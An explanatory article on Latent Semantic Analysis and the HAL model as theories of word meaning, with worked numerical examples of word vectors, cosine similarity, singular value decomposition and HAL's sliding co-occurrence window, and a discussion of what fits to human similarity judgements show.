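# Latent Semantic Analysis and HAL as models of word meaning, and what word-relatedness benchmarks show about semantics

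## Word meaning as a pattern of use

Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA) and the Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL) are computer models of word meaning from the 1990s. Both use a corpus, a large body of text, to produce a word vector for each word, which is a list of numbers that summarises the contexts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Linguists call such models distributional because they use the distribution of words across contexts. Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais proposed LSA as a theory of how people learn and store meanings. Kevin Lund and Curt Burgess, psychologists at the University of California, Riverside, built HAL.

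Both models were meant to be psychological from the start. Lund and Burgess (1996), in *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence*, called HAL a "representational model of semantic memory", meaning the part of memory that holds what words and things mean. The builders of both models cited human data as support. Distances between the vectors partly predict which synonym people choose, how alike they rate two words, and how much faster they recognise a word just after a related one. How much this shows about meaning is disputed. A model could predict very well how alike people find *dog* and *puppy* and still leave out most of what they know about either word.

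### What there is to explain about the word "dog"

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, set out what a psychological theory of word meaning has to cover. They begin with the dominant view in philosophy and linguistics, that meaning is a relation between words and the world. In its simplest version, the meaning of *dog* is the set of all dogs, and a speaker uses the word correctly when applying it to a member of that set. This relation between a word and the things it applies to is called reference. Language would be of little use without it. For example, telling someone to look for blueberries over the hill helps only if they know which kind of fruit the word refers to.

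It is awkward to identify the meaning of *dog* with the set of dogs. Thousands of dogs are born and die every day, and hardly any dog alive now was alive thirty years ago, yet the word has kept its meaning. Formal semanticists answer that *dog* picks out a set in every possible situation, which also accounts for sentences about what dogs would chase if there were no cats. But as Lake and Murphy point out, nobody can hold infinitely many sets of dogs in their head. People must therefore represent the word's meaning in some smaller form.

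Philosophers since the German logician Gottlob Frege have distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, which is the way it presents the thing it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but a person can understand both phrases without realising this, so the two must differ in something other than reference. Psychologists usually read the sense of *dog* as a kind of mental description, such as "has four legs and fur, barks, and chases smaller animals". Many also treat the word as a pointer to a concept, which is a piece of the speaker's general knowledge. In Lake and Murphy's example, Marjorie cannot come to a reception because of Fred, and she explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener has to work out that Fred needs feeding and letting out. Marjorie mentions neither need because she counts on the word *dog* to bring them to mind.

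People who know the word "dog" can use it to describe a dog in front of them or ask for one. They can also follow an instruction about a dog, make sense of a new phrase such as "apartment dog", and revise their beliefs when someone tells them something about dogs. A theory that gave the right reference and a plausible sense for the word would be incomplete if it didn't explain how these contribute to such behaviour. Some philosophers and psychologists treat use as primary. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language", and the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles argued in 1991 that to know a word is to know when to produce it and how to understand it.

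### The distributional hypothesis

A corpus preserves only part of a word's use, the other words that occur around it. The distributional hypothesis is the idea that these surrounding words are informative about the word's meaning. Writers usually credit it to two linguists of the 1950s, Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain.

In "Distributional Structure" (1954), Harris compared the words *oculist*, *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* can replace each other in nearly every sentence, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some of their contexts. Harris drew a general rule from such cases: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution" (quoted in Sahlgren, 2008, *The distributional hypothesis*). If words A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the contexts of A and B will often differ more too.

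The rule compares words only with other words, so it doesn't explain a word on its own or the things it refers to. Sahlgren traces this outlook to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word has value only through its contrasts with other words in the same language. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can refer to the same animal, but English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat, so *sheep* is used more narrowly. This kind of account is designed to leave out reference. Harris wanted linguistics to avoid using meaning as an explanation, and he knew that shared contexts can mislead. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, cite his example "bumped into a pole", which can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with a Polish person.

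Firth's sentence "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" has become the field's standard motto, but his theory was much wider. Brunila and LaViolette show that the sentence concerned collocation, a word's habitual neighbours, and that for Firth collocation was one mode of meaning among several. A full analysis also had to include what he called the context of situation: the people talking, what they do, the objects around them, and the effects of what they say. His student T. F. Mitchell analysed the language of buying and selling in Libyan markets in this way. LSA and HAL are built from text alone, so they have no access to such situations. Brunila and LaViolette also found that the vector papers of the 1990s, including those on LSA and HAL, generally cited neither Firth nor Harris. Citing them as founders became common later.

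The distributional hypothesis has a weak and a strong form, and much of the argument over LSA and HAL depends on which one is meant. Lenci (2008) distinguished the two in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*. The weak form holds that a word's meaning influences which words people combine it with, so its distribution is evidence about its meaning. Beth Levin, for example, grouped English verbs by the sentence patterns they share, then looked for the element of meaning that would explain each group. Almost any theory of meaning can accept the weak form, including one that treats meanings as concepts or as relations to the world.

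The strong form holds that distribution helps to produce meaning in the mind. On this view, a person who meets a word repeatedly in different contexts builds an abstract summary of the contexts in which it belongs, and this summary is at least part of their knowledge of the word. Miller and Charles held a version of this view, and Lenci also groups LSA and HAL under the strong form. Versions of the strong form can differ on whether contexts supply all of a word's mental representation or only part of it. Lenci favours the second position, and suspects that contexts contribute more to abstract words such as *society*, which people learn mostly through language, than to concrete words such as *dog*.

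Both the weak and strong forms of the distributional hypothesis predict that words with similar meanings will have similar distributions in text. In the weak form, the meanings cause the pattern in the text, while in the strong form, the pattern in the text causes the mental representations. Even a high correlation between meaning and distribution does not show which causes which.

### Word vectors, the cosine and rank correlation

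Testing either form takes numbers. Suppose that a small corpus contains the words *dog*, *puppy* and *truck*, and that an analyst counts how often each one occurs close to *vet* and close to *road*. (The counts are invented.)

| | near *vet* | near *road* |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 24 | 7 |
| *puppy* | 4 | 3 |
| *truck* | 0 | 10 |

Each row is a two-dimensional word vector, which can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow whose two numbers give the distance across and the distance up. By Pythagoras, the arrow for *dog* is 25 units long (24² + 7² = 625 = 25²). The arrow for *puppy* is 5 units long, and the arrow for *truck* is 10.

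The obvious measure of likeness is the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows, and here it gives a bad answer. *Puppy* lies about 20 units from *dog* and only 8 from *truck*. The reason is that *puppy* and *truck* are both rare in this corpus, so both arrows are short. The cosine removes the effect of length by comparing directions only. To compute it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the lengths:

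- *dog* and *puppy*: (24 × 4 + 7 × 3) / (25 × 5) = 117/125 = 0.94
- *puppy* and *truck*: (4 × 0 + 3 × 10) / (5 × 10) = 30/50 = 0.60
- *dog* and *truck*: (24 × 0 + 7 × 10) / (25 × 10) = 70/250 = 0.28

A cosine of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Raw counts are never negative, so their cosines cannot fall below 0, but many models transform the counts first, which can make the cosines negative. LSA uses the cosine. For HAL, Lund and Burgess used distances after scaling all vectors to the same length, which deals with the same problem. Real models differ from the example mainly in having hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two, and in how they transform the counts.

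Researchers commonly use rank correlation to compare a model with people. They rank word pairs once by average human rating and once by cosine, then compute how well the two orders match, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the exact reverse. Because only the order counts, the invented model would score 1 if the average human ratings for the three pairs above were 9.5, 1.2 and 1.0 out of 10, even though its cosine for *puppy* and *truck* is far closer to the top of the scale than the human rating is.

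### Osgood's semantic differential

The idea of representing words as points in a space predates the computing power that LSA and HAL needed. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, credits its first use in psychology to Charles Osgood and his colleagues in 1957. That year, *The Measurement of Meaning*, by Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, presented a technique called the semantic differential, in which people rate a word on a series of scales between opposites, such as good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. Ratings on many of the scales are correlated, and statistical analysis reduces most of the variation to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Each word's three scores form a vector.

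Lund and Burgess saw two drawbacks in having people supply those numbers. The experimenter has to choose the scales beforehand and hope that they capture enough. The work also grows quickly, since each rater must judge every word on every scale. HAL's vocabulary had about 70,000 items, so even fifty scales would have required 3.5 million judgements from a single rater. Counting co-occurrences in text avoids this labour and makes the choice of dimensions, in their words, "if not principled, at least no longer arbitrary".

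A more basic objection is that nobody could learn what a word means from three such scores. *Lexical Semantics (Jurafsky Martin)*, a set of notes on a well-known textbook, reproduces ratings on three dimensions close to Osgood's: pleasantness, intensity of emotion, and degree of control. *Courageous* scores 8.05, 5.5 and 7.38, and *music* scores 7.67, 5.57 and 6.5. The cosine between them is 0.999, almost the maximum of 1, although *courageous* describes people who face danger and *music* refers to organised sound. The scores do capture a real similarity, since people respond to both words warmly and with a feeling of control. But someone who had only the scores could not use either word or identify anything it applies to. The linguist Uriel Weinreich reviewed Osgood's book at length in *Travels through semantic space* (1958), and Osgood replied the next year.

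LSA and HAL use many dimensions, which can separate *courageous* from *music*. But a longer list of numbers doesn't necessarily supply what the short one lacked. Three hundred numbers per word could distinguish every word in English, and a reader who knew none of the words still couldn't use the numbers to identify a dog.

### Three things a good fit might support

If a model's cosines agree closely with human ratings, the most cautious conclusion is that the model is a useful measure. Programs that search documents, detect plagiarism or summarise texts need some estimate of how closely two words are connected, and *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology analysis* (Harispe, Ranwez and colleagues, 2017) surveys many such uses. Its simplest example is that a program should rate *coffee* as closer to *sugar* than to *cat*, and that counting co-occurrences in text will produce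 this result. For these uses, it doesn't matter whether people's minds do anything similar. Lake and Murphy remark that few engineers would complain if an accurate translation system worked differently from a human translator.

A bolder conclusion is that text contains the information on which the judgements depend. A good fit is strong evidence for this, because a procedure with no input except text can only have found the information there. This is the weak distributional hypothesis, supported by a measurement. It leaves open where people get the same information. The people who wrote the corpus have seen dogs and drunk coffee, and their writing reflects it. Lund and Burgess acknowledged that their method draws on judgements about meaning "implicitly expressed" by the writers. A reader of the corpus and a child with a puppy might arrive at the same ratings in different ways.

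The boldest of the three claims is that people represent meaning in this way, so that what a speaker has in mind for *dog* is, or works like, a vector distilled from contexts. This is the strong hypothesis, and it makes LSA and HAL theories in psychology. Lake and Murphy separate it from the further claim that people also learn their vectors as the models do, which they find even less plausible. One would expect a high correlation with ratings if people stored meanings as vectors, but also if they stored descriptions, images or concepts tied to perception, provided that these made *dog* and *puppy* similar and *dog* and *truck* different.

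## How Latent Semantic Analysis turns text into word vectors

LSA began as a way to find documents. Most search systems of the 1980s looked for documents that contained the words in the user's query. This often failed, because people describe the same thing in many ways. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) reports that two people choose the same main keyword for a familiar object less than 20% of the time. In an example from Dumais's *Latent Semantic Analysis* (2004), a search for *cars* misses any document that mentions only automobiles.

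Deerwester and colleagues, most of whom worked at the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, treated the words in a document as a small and partly random sample of the words its writer could have used on the same topic. Suppose that *access* and *retrieval* each occur in 100 documents, and that 95 of the documents with *access* also contain *retrieval*. The other five are probably about the same topic and just happen to lack the second word, so a search for *retrieval* should return them too. Latent Semantic Analysis estimates such missing words from patterns across the whole collection. The patterns are "latent" because no single document displays them. Deerwester and colleagues explain in a footnote that "semantic" refers only to correlations in the way words appear in documents.

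The first tests gave mixed results. On a collection of 1,033 medical abstracts, an average of 51% of the documents the method returned were relevant, compared with 45% for plain word matching. On 1,460 abstracts in information science, the figure was 11% for both methods. The medical collection may have been unusually easy, since its compilers seem to have built it from keyword searches on the test topics, which would make the topics distinct. Dumais later reported an advantage of about 30% on the medical abstracts, but still none on some other collections, for reasons she called unclear.

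Landauer and Dumais (1997) write in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* that the technique started as "a practical expedient" for retrieval, and that the psychological theory grew out of later, successful simulations of vocabulary learning. The designers had thus chosen most parts of the model because they improved searches, and gave them a psychological interpretation afterwards.

### The word-by-passage table

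LSA starts by counting how often each word occurs in each passage. Landauer and Dumais illustrate this with the titles of nine technical memoranda, an example that they took over from the 1990 paper. Five of the titles (c1 to c5) are about how people interact with computers, such as "Human machine interface for ABC computer applications". The other four (m1 to m4) are about graph theory, the mathematics of networks, in which *minor* is a technical term. Each title counts as one passage and gets a column. Each of the twelve content words that occur in at least two titles gets a row. Six of the rows look like this, with the graph theory titles on the left:

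| | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *human* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *user* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *system* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *survey* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *trees* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *minors* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is already a word vector, though a poor one. *Human* and *user* never occur in the same title, so their cosine is 0, the same as for *human* and *minors*. Landauer and Dumais compare the rows by correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each row's average from its entries. Words that share no titles then get a negative score, which is −.38 for *human* and *user* and −.29 for *human* and *minors*. *User* scores lower only because it occurs without *human* in three titles, while *minors* does so in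 two.

### Weighting the counts

The nine-title example uses raw counts. For a real corpus, LSA first replaces each count with

ln(1 + count) / (entropy of the word).

The logarithm makes each further occurrence of a word within a passage count for less than the one before. A word that occurs once in a passage scores 0.69 before the division, and a word that occurs twice scores 1.10, so two occurrences in the same passage add less than two in different passages (1.39 in total). This is sensible for retrieval, since a second mention of *trees* adds little information about a passage's topic.

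Entropy measures how widely a word is scattered over the corpus. If p is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in a given passage, its entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over all passages. A word that occurs once in each of four passages has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, and a word that occurs once in each of a thousand has an entropy of ln 1000, or 6.91. After the division, one occurrence of the first word has a weight of 0.50 and one occurrence of the second only 0.10. Widely scattered words such as *the* and *of* lose most of their influence, because they give very little information about which passage they came from. The encyclopaedia model leaves out words found in a single passage, whose entropy of zero would make the division impossible. Later versions of LSA often multiply by a weight that runs from 1 for a word confined to one passage down to 0 for a word spread evenly over all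 of them. *Latent semantic analysis* (Evangelopoulos, 2013) describes this variant and finds that in a small test it sorts documents into the same groups as another common weighting.

Landauer and Dumais relate both parts of the formula to the psychology of learning. The logarithm resembles the curve of simple learning, in which early repetitions help most, and it gives more weight to repetitions spread over several occasions, which people also remember better. Dividing by entropy resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns little from a signal that occurs all the time. These parallels are suggestive, but engineers had already adopted such weightings because they improved searches. Landauer and Dumais ask whether retrieval systems work best when they imitate human association, or whether some general logic makes retrieval and human association alike.

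### Singular value decomposition

The next step is singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites the table X as the product of three smaller tables:

X = WSC′

Every word and every passage has a score on each dimension. Multiplying a word's score by a passage's score, and then by a constant for the dimension called its singular value, gives an estimate of the number in that cell of the table. For the first dimension, SVD finds the scores that minimize the sum of the squared errors in these estimates. A second dimension is then fitted to the errors left by the first, and so on. W holds the word scores, C holds the passage scores, and S holds the singular values. (The prime mark means that C's rows and columns are swapped so that the multiplication works.) Nine dimensions are enough to reproduce the nine-title table exactly.

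LSA keeps the dimensions with the largest singular values and drops the rest. In the example, the singular values range from 3.34 to 0.36, and Landauer and Dumais keep the top two. On the first dimension, *system* scores .64, *user* .40 and *human* .22, while *trees* and *minors* score close to zero. On the second, *trees* scores .49 and *minors* .45, while *user* scores .06 and *human* −.11. The two dimensions roughly match the two topics of the titles, but the procedure doesn't name them. Deerwester and colleagues called such dimensions "artificial concepts" and did not try to interpret them.

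Two dimensions can only approximate the original table, and the way the approximation goes wrong is useful. The title of m4 is "Graph minors: A survey", so the count for *trees* in that column is 0. *Trees* has scores of .01 and .49 on the two dimensions, and m4 has scores of .08 and .53. The new entry is

(.01 × 3.34 × .08) + (.49 × 2.54 × .53) = 0.66.

Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998), in *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, suggest reading this as an estimate of how often *trees* would occur, on average, in titles that contain *graph* and *minors*. The entry for *survey* in the same column falls from 1 to 0.42. *Survey* also occurs in a title about computers, so it reveals little about the topic. Here are the same six rows after the reduction:

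| | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *human* | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| *user* | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| *system* | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| *survey* | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
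| *trees* | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0.23 | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.14 |
| *minors* | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.21 | 0.15 |

The correlation between the rows for *human* and *user* has risen from −.38 to .94, while the correlation between *human* and *minors* has fallen from −.29 to −.83. These changes come from the words that the three words occur with. *Human* shares a title with *interface* and *computer* in c1, and with *system* and *EPS* (the name of a computer system) in c4. *User* never occurs in the same title as *human*, but it shares titles with all four of those words. *Minors* shares a title with none of them. To reproduce the counts of the four words with so few dimensions, SVD has to give *human* and *user* similar scores, and no dimension is left to record that the two never occur together.

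In practice, researchers multiply each word's scores by the singular values and use the results as its vector, without rebuilding the whole table. *Human* becomes (0.73, −0.28), *user* becomes (1.34, 0.15) and *minors* becomes (0.10, 1.14). The reduction raises the cosine between *human* and *user* from 0 to 0.89 and lowers the cosine between *human* and *minors* from 0 to −0.27.

The titles also fall into two clear groups. The average correlation among the five titles about computers rises from .02 to .92, and among the four about graph theory from .44 to 1.00. This grouping is tidier than it should be, since titles m1 and m4 share none of the twelve words yet are practically identical in two dimensions. Deerwester and colleagues said that they had picked the documents and words so that two dimensions would give a good result, so the example shows how the method works but is not evidence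 that it works in general. The result also depends heavily on how many dimensions are kept. The third singular value, 2.35, is nearly as large as the second, 2.54, so the singular values don't justify stopping at two. Keeping the third dimension would cut the cosine of *human* and *user* from 0.89 to about 0.25, and keeping all nine would return it to 0.

### The three houses

Landauer and Dumais use an example with three houses to explain why discarding information, which does not usually improve an estimate, might do so in LSA. Jack sits on a hill and tells Jill over the telephone how far apart the houses look. House A is 5 units from house B and 5 from house C, and B and C are 8 units apart. Jill can draw a triangle with those sides, so she has no reason to doubt the figures. Then Jack adds that all three houses stand on the same straight, flat road. On a straight line the longest distance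 must equal the sum of the other two, and 5 + 5 is not 8, so Jill now knows that the estimates contain errors. She can correct them by shortening the two small distances and lengthening the large one by about a tenth each, which gives roughly 4.5, 4.5 and 9.

Jill has improved every estimate without measuring anything again, because she learned the number of dimensions, which limits the possible sets of distances. If the road had been curved, forcing the houses onto a straight line would have made her estimates worse.

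In LSA, words replace the houses, and co-occurrence counts replace Jack's rough estimates. The counts are noisy, and a count of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Semantic* and *carburetor* rarely occur together because they are unrelated, while *overweight* and *corpulent* rarely do because a writer who has used one doesn't need the other. *Gears* and *brakes* may not occur together because they belong to different parts of the same object, but both occur with *cars*. Fitting all the words into one space at once lets such indirect links influence the result. SVD computes each word's vector from every cell of the table, so changing a single count will usually alter every word's vector at least slightly.

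The comparison with the houses relies on Landauer and Dumais's assumption that a writer's word meanings are arranged in a space with a certain number of dimensions, and that words chosen for the same passage tend to lie close together in it. A reader who reconstructs the space with the same number of dimensions will then recover the distances best. Jack could see the road, but researchers can't observe the dimensionality of English, so they have to try different numbers and keep the one that works best on some outside task. For the medical abstracts, the share of relevant documents rose from 25% with 10 dimensions to 52% with 100. For their psychological model, Landauer and Dumais used a synonym test to help them settle on about 300. Evangelopoulos cites a review in which different studies used anywhere from 6 to 1,936 dimensions. A number that varies so much with the corpus and the task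 is hard to regard as a fixed property of the human mind, though it may still be a good setting for a particular task.

### From nine titles to an encyclopaedia

The model that Landauer and Dumais compared with people used 4.6 million words from an encyclopaedia for young students. They took a sample from each of its 30,473 articles, using the whole text or the first 2,000 characters, whichever was shorter. The samples averaged 151 words. The table had a column for each sample and a row for each of the 60,768 words that occurred in at least two samples. At least 99.75% of its roughly 1.85 billion cells must have been empty, because there were only 4.6 million words to count. After weighting the counts and applying SVD, Landauer and Dumais kept about 300 dimensions, which reduced each word's row from 30,473 numbers to about 300. In 1997 a powerful workstation could do the calculation for a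 table of roughly this size in two to four hours.

The only input was text, but people had already sorted it. Each sample came from an article on a different subject, so words in the same sample nearly always shared a topic. Landauer and Dumais acknowledge that this might help the model more than children's ordinary reading would. They also note a disadvantage of cutting articles at 2,000 characters, which is that some samples were very short, such as cross-references between entries, and some long ones changed topic halfway through.

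### Passages as averages of their words

SVD produces vectors for both words and passages. Landauer and colleagues describe a word's meaning in LSA as a kind of average of the meanings of the passages it occurs in, and a passage's meaning as a kind of average of the meanings of its words. Because each is defined in terms of the other, SVD solves for both at once, much as one can solve two equations with two unknowns.

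The same rule gives a vector to any new piece of text. In the nine-title example, Deerwester and colleagues tried the query "human computer interaction". *Interaction* is not among the twelve words, so they placed the query at the average of *human* and *computer*, rescaled it, and looked for titles with a cosine of about .9 or more. All five titles about computers met this threshold, and none of the four about graph theory did. Word matching would have missed titles c3 and c5, which contain none of the words in the query.

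The average of a passage's word vectors can also lie close to words that the passage doesn't contain. Landauer and Dumais averaged the encyclopaedia vectors for the words in "The player caught the high fly to left field". The vector for *fly* on its own is much closer to *insect* and *airplane* than to *ball* and *baseball*, but the average had a cosine of .37 with *ball* and .31 with *baseball*, compared with .17 with *insect* and .18 with *airplane*. They also describe a study of four versions of a text about the heart, which earlier researchers had written to differ in how well one sentence led to the next. The average cosine between neighbouring sentences had a correlation of .93 with students' comprehension scores, although four texts are very few for a correlation. Counting shared words failed to predict the scores.

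In a larger test, Landauer, Laham and Foltz, in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition*, represented each student's essay as the average of its word vectors. They found the ten most similar essays in a set that experts had already marked, and combined the marks of those ten with a measure of how much information about the subject the essay contained. On three sets of essays, the resulting scores correlated .80, .64 and .84 with the average marks of two human readers, whose marks correlated .83, .65 and .82 with each other. Averages of word vectors evidently preserve much of what readers reward in an essay, although readers also reward the right vocabulary, which an average records directly.

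### What the model leaves out

LSA only counts the words in each passage and doesn't use their order, so two sentences made of the same words get the same vector even if they mean different things. It doesn't use grammar either, and it treats a word as a string of letters between spaces, so *independent* and *independence* start out as unrelated as any other two words. They end up with a cosine of .60 only because they occur in similar passages. The model also has no information about how words sound or what people see, feel or intend to do. The 1998 introduction to the method concedes that its picture of reality must be "somewhat sterile and bloodless", but adds that writers put much of their experience into words. Landauer and Dumais consider these gaps handicaps when comparing the model with a child, who can draw on all these sources.

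Landauer and Dumais propose only that the brain stores and reprocesses experience in some way that has approximately the same effect as SVD. They do not suppose that anyone remembers every passage perfectly and then carries out an SVD on them all. They compare this with research on the senses, which uses Fourier analysis to break signals down into frequencies. Researchers infer from this that the nervous system's response reflects the frequencies in the signal, not that it runs the same algorithm as a computer. Landauer and Dumais also show that a simple neural network could do the same job as SVD, with one unit for each word, one for each passage, and a middle layer of a few hundred units. They leave open how a real brain would arrive at such a result and how it would settle on the right number of dimensions.

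## How HAL turns text into word vectors, and what later models changed

LSA counts words in passages, so it needs a corpus divided into articles, titles or paragraphs. HAL runs over continuous text and records how close words are to each other, so its table has a row and a column for each word.

### The sliding window

HAL moves a fixed-width window through the corpus one word at a time. Whenever a new word enters the window, HAL weights the words just before it, giving nearer words larger weights. In a window of five words, the word immediately before the new one gets 5, the next one back gets 4, and so on down to 1. Lund and Burgess call the weights "inversely proportional" to the number of words in between, although in their example the weights fall in equal steps. Shaoul (2008), in *Optimizing HAL Parameter Space for Predicting Lexical Access and Semantic Decision Latency*, notes that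 Lund and Burgess gave no reason for preferring this scheme to others.

Lund and Burgess work through the sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell". (It is grammatical, and means that the horse fell after someone raced it past the barn.) The program produces this table:

| | *barn* | *fell* | *horse* | *past* | *raced* | *the* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *barn* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
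| *fell* | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| *horse* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| *past* | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| *raced* | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *the* | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In HAL's table for the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell," the row for *barn* has a 4 for *past*, which stands two places before *barn*. It has a 3 for *raced* and a 2 for *horse*. *The* gets a 6 because it occurs twice, once just before *barn* (5) and once five places before it (1). The weights depend only on nearness, so the row for *fell* has a 5 for *barn* and only a 1 for *horse*, although it was the horse that fell.

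Each weight goes into a single cell, in the row of the later word and the column of the earlier one. A word's row therefore holds the weights for the words that came before it, and its column holds the weights for the words that came after it. For example, the 5 in the row for *fell* and the column for *barn* means that *barn* came just before *fell*. A word's full vector joins its row to its column. For *barn*, the row is (0, 0, 2, 4, 3, 6) and the column is (0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the vector has twelve entries, two for each word in the vocabulary.

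After one sentence, the vector for *barn* reflects a single occurrence of the word. Burgess (1998), in *From simple associations to the building blocks of language*, explains that each further occurrence adds its weights to the old ones, so the final vector combines the weights from every occurrence in the corpus.

### The 1996 model

In February 1995, Lund and Burgess collected about 160 million words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. This was roughly 35 times as many words as in the encyclopaedia sample used for LSA. Usenet had an almost unlimited supply of text on every sort of topic, and they liked that it was conversational and noisy, like speech. The vocabulary included every item that occurred at least 50 times, about 70,000 in all. Burgess reports that in a later version, built from 300 million words, only about half of the items appeared in a standard computer dictionary.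 The others were names, slang, misspellings and symbols.

A table with 70,000 rows and 70,000 columns has 4.9 billion cells, and each word's vector has 140,000 entries. To compare two vectors x and y, Lund and Burgess scaled them to the same length and computed a Minkowski distance:

distance = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ʳ)^(1/r)

The formula takes the absolute difference between the two vectors on each entry, raises it to the power r, adds up the results and takes the r-th root. With r = 2, this gives straight-line distance. With r = 1, it gives "city-block" distance, the sum of the differences, which is like the length of a walk along a grid of streets. Two points that differ by 3 on one entry and by 4 on another are 5 apart in a straight line and 7 apart by city blocks. Large differences have more influence on straight-line distance than on city-block distance.

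For vectors of length 1, the straight-line distance gives the same information as the cosine, since distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine. After scaling to length 1, the invented vectors for *dog* and *truck* (cosine 0.28) would be 1.2 apart, and those for *puppy* and *truck* (cosine 0.60) would be 0.89 apart. HAL and LSA therefore differ much more in what their vectors contain than in how they compare them.

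Lund and Burgess found that their results depended on only 100 to 200 of the 140,000 entries in each vector, the ones that varied most from word to word. An entry that is nearly the same for every word can't help tell words apart. Burgess still used the full vectors in most of his simulations, because computing the variances of such a large table took more work than it saved. He suspected that human memory needs far fewer than 140,000 dimensions.

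### Neighbours and maps

As a first test, Lund and Burgess picked twenty words of middling frequency at random and ranked the entire vocabulary by distance from each, using a ten-word window. They printed the five nearest neighbours for six of the twenty:

| Word | Five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| *jugs* | *juice, butter, vinegar, bottles, cans* |
| *leningrad* | *rome, iran, dresden, azerbaijan, tibet* |
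| *lipstick* | *lace, pink, cream, purple, soft* |
| *triumph* | *beauty, prime, grand, former, rolling* |
| *cardboard* | *plastic, rubber, glass, thin, tiny* |
| *monopoly* | *threat, huge, moral, gun, large* |

The lists for *jugs* and *cardboard* contain other containers and materials, along with things that go in jugs. The list for *leningrad* contains only places, though it mixes cities with countries. The lists for the abstract words *monopoly* and *triumph* are much worse. Lund and Burgess count *monopoly* and *threat* as associated, and conclude that near neighbours share aspects of meaning. But it is hard to see what *triumph* shares with *former* or *rolling*.

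Burgess later gave two better examples. The neighbours of *frightened* were *scared, upset, shy, embarrassed, anxious* and *worried*, and those of *beatles* were *original, band, song, movie, album* and *songs*. When he and his colleagues showed people such lists, participants guessed the exact word each list belonged to about 20% of the time, which is impressive with so many words to choose from. Their wrong guesses were often close in meaning. But they brought their own understanding of *band* and *album* to the task. Burgess calls the neighbourhoods more connotative than denotative, because they suggest what the Beatles were about without stating that they were a group of English musicians.

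Lund and Burgess also mapped words for animals, body parts and places using multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a flat page so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The places formed a clearly separate group, and the animals and body parts were mostly apart from each other, except that *tooth* landed among the animals. Lund and Burgess's explanation, that teeth are a particularly noticeable part of an animal, may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the map.

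A later map separated past-tense verbs such as *knew* and *threw* from participles such as *taken* and *shown*, but it placed the participle *seen* among the past-tense verbs. Burgess traced this to people who write "I seen it", a more convincing explanation because anyone can look for that usage in the corpus. Since a flat map loses most of the information in 140,000 dimensions, he also compared distances within and between groups in the full space, and found that the groups on his maps were reliably distinct.

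### How HAL differs from LSA

Burgess calls the two models "very close cousins". Their main differences are these:

| | LSA | HAL |
|---|---|---|
| A word's context | the whole passage | nearby words |
| Columns of the table | passages | words |
| Distance between words in the text | ignored | nearer words weigh more |
| Word order | lost | separate entries for before and after |
| Reduction of dimensions | SVD, usually to a few hundred | optional |

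LSA counts words by passage, while HAL counts them within a window of nearby words, and this difference partly determines the choice of corpus. According to *Natural Language Processing for Financial Regulation* (2023), LSA uses documents that already have boundaries, whereas HAL can use unsegmented text. LSA favours words that belong to the same topic, because it treats all the words in an article about hospitals, for example, as equally close. HAL's window makes it more sensitive to the role a word plays in its sentence.

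Keeping word order strengthens this sensitivity. English nouns often follow *the*, and verbs often follow *to*, so a table that separates what comes before a word from what comes after it contains a lot of information about grammar. On Burgess's maps, nouns, verbs, prepositions and determiners (words such as *the* and *this*) fell into different regions. The determiners divided further into articles, demonstratives such as *these*, and possessives such as *her*, even though all three can precede the same noun. However, HAL records order only around individual words, and its table contains no vector for a whole sentence. Burgess recommended HAL for words and relations among a few words, and said LSA had been more successful with sentences and longer texts.

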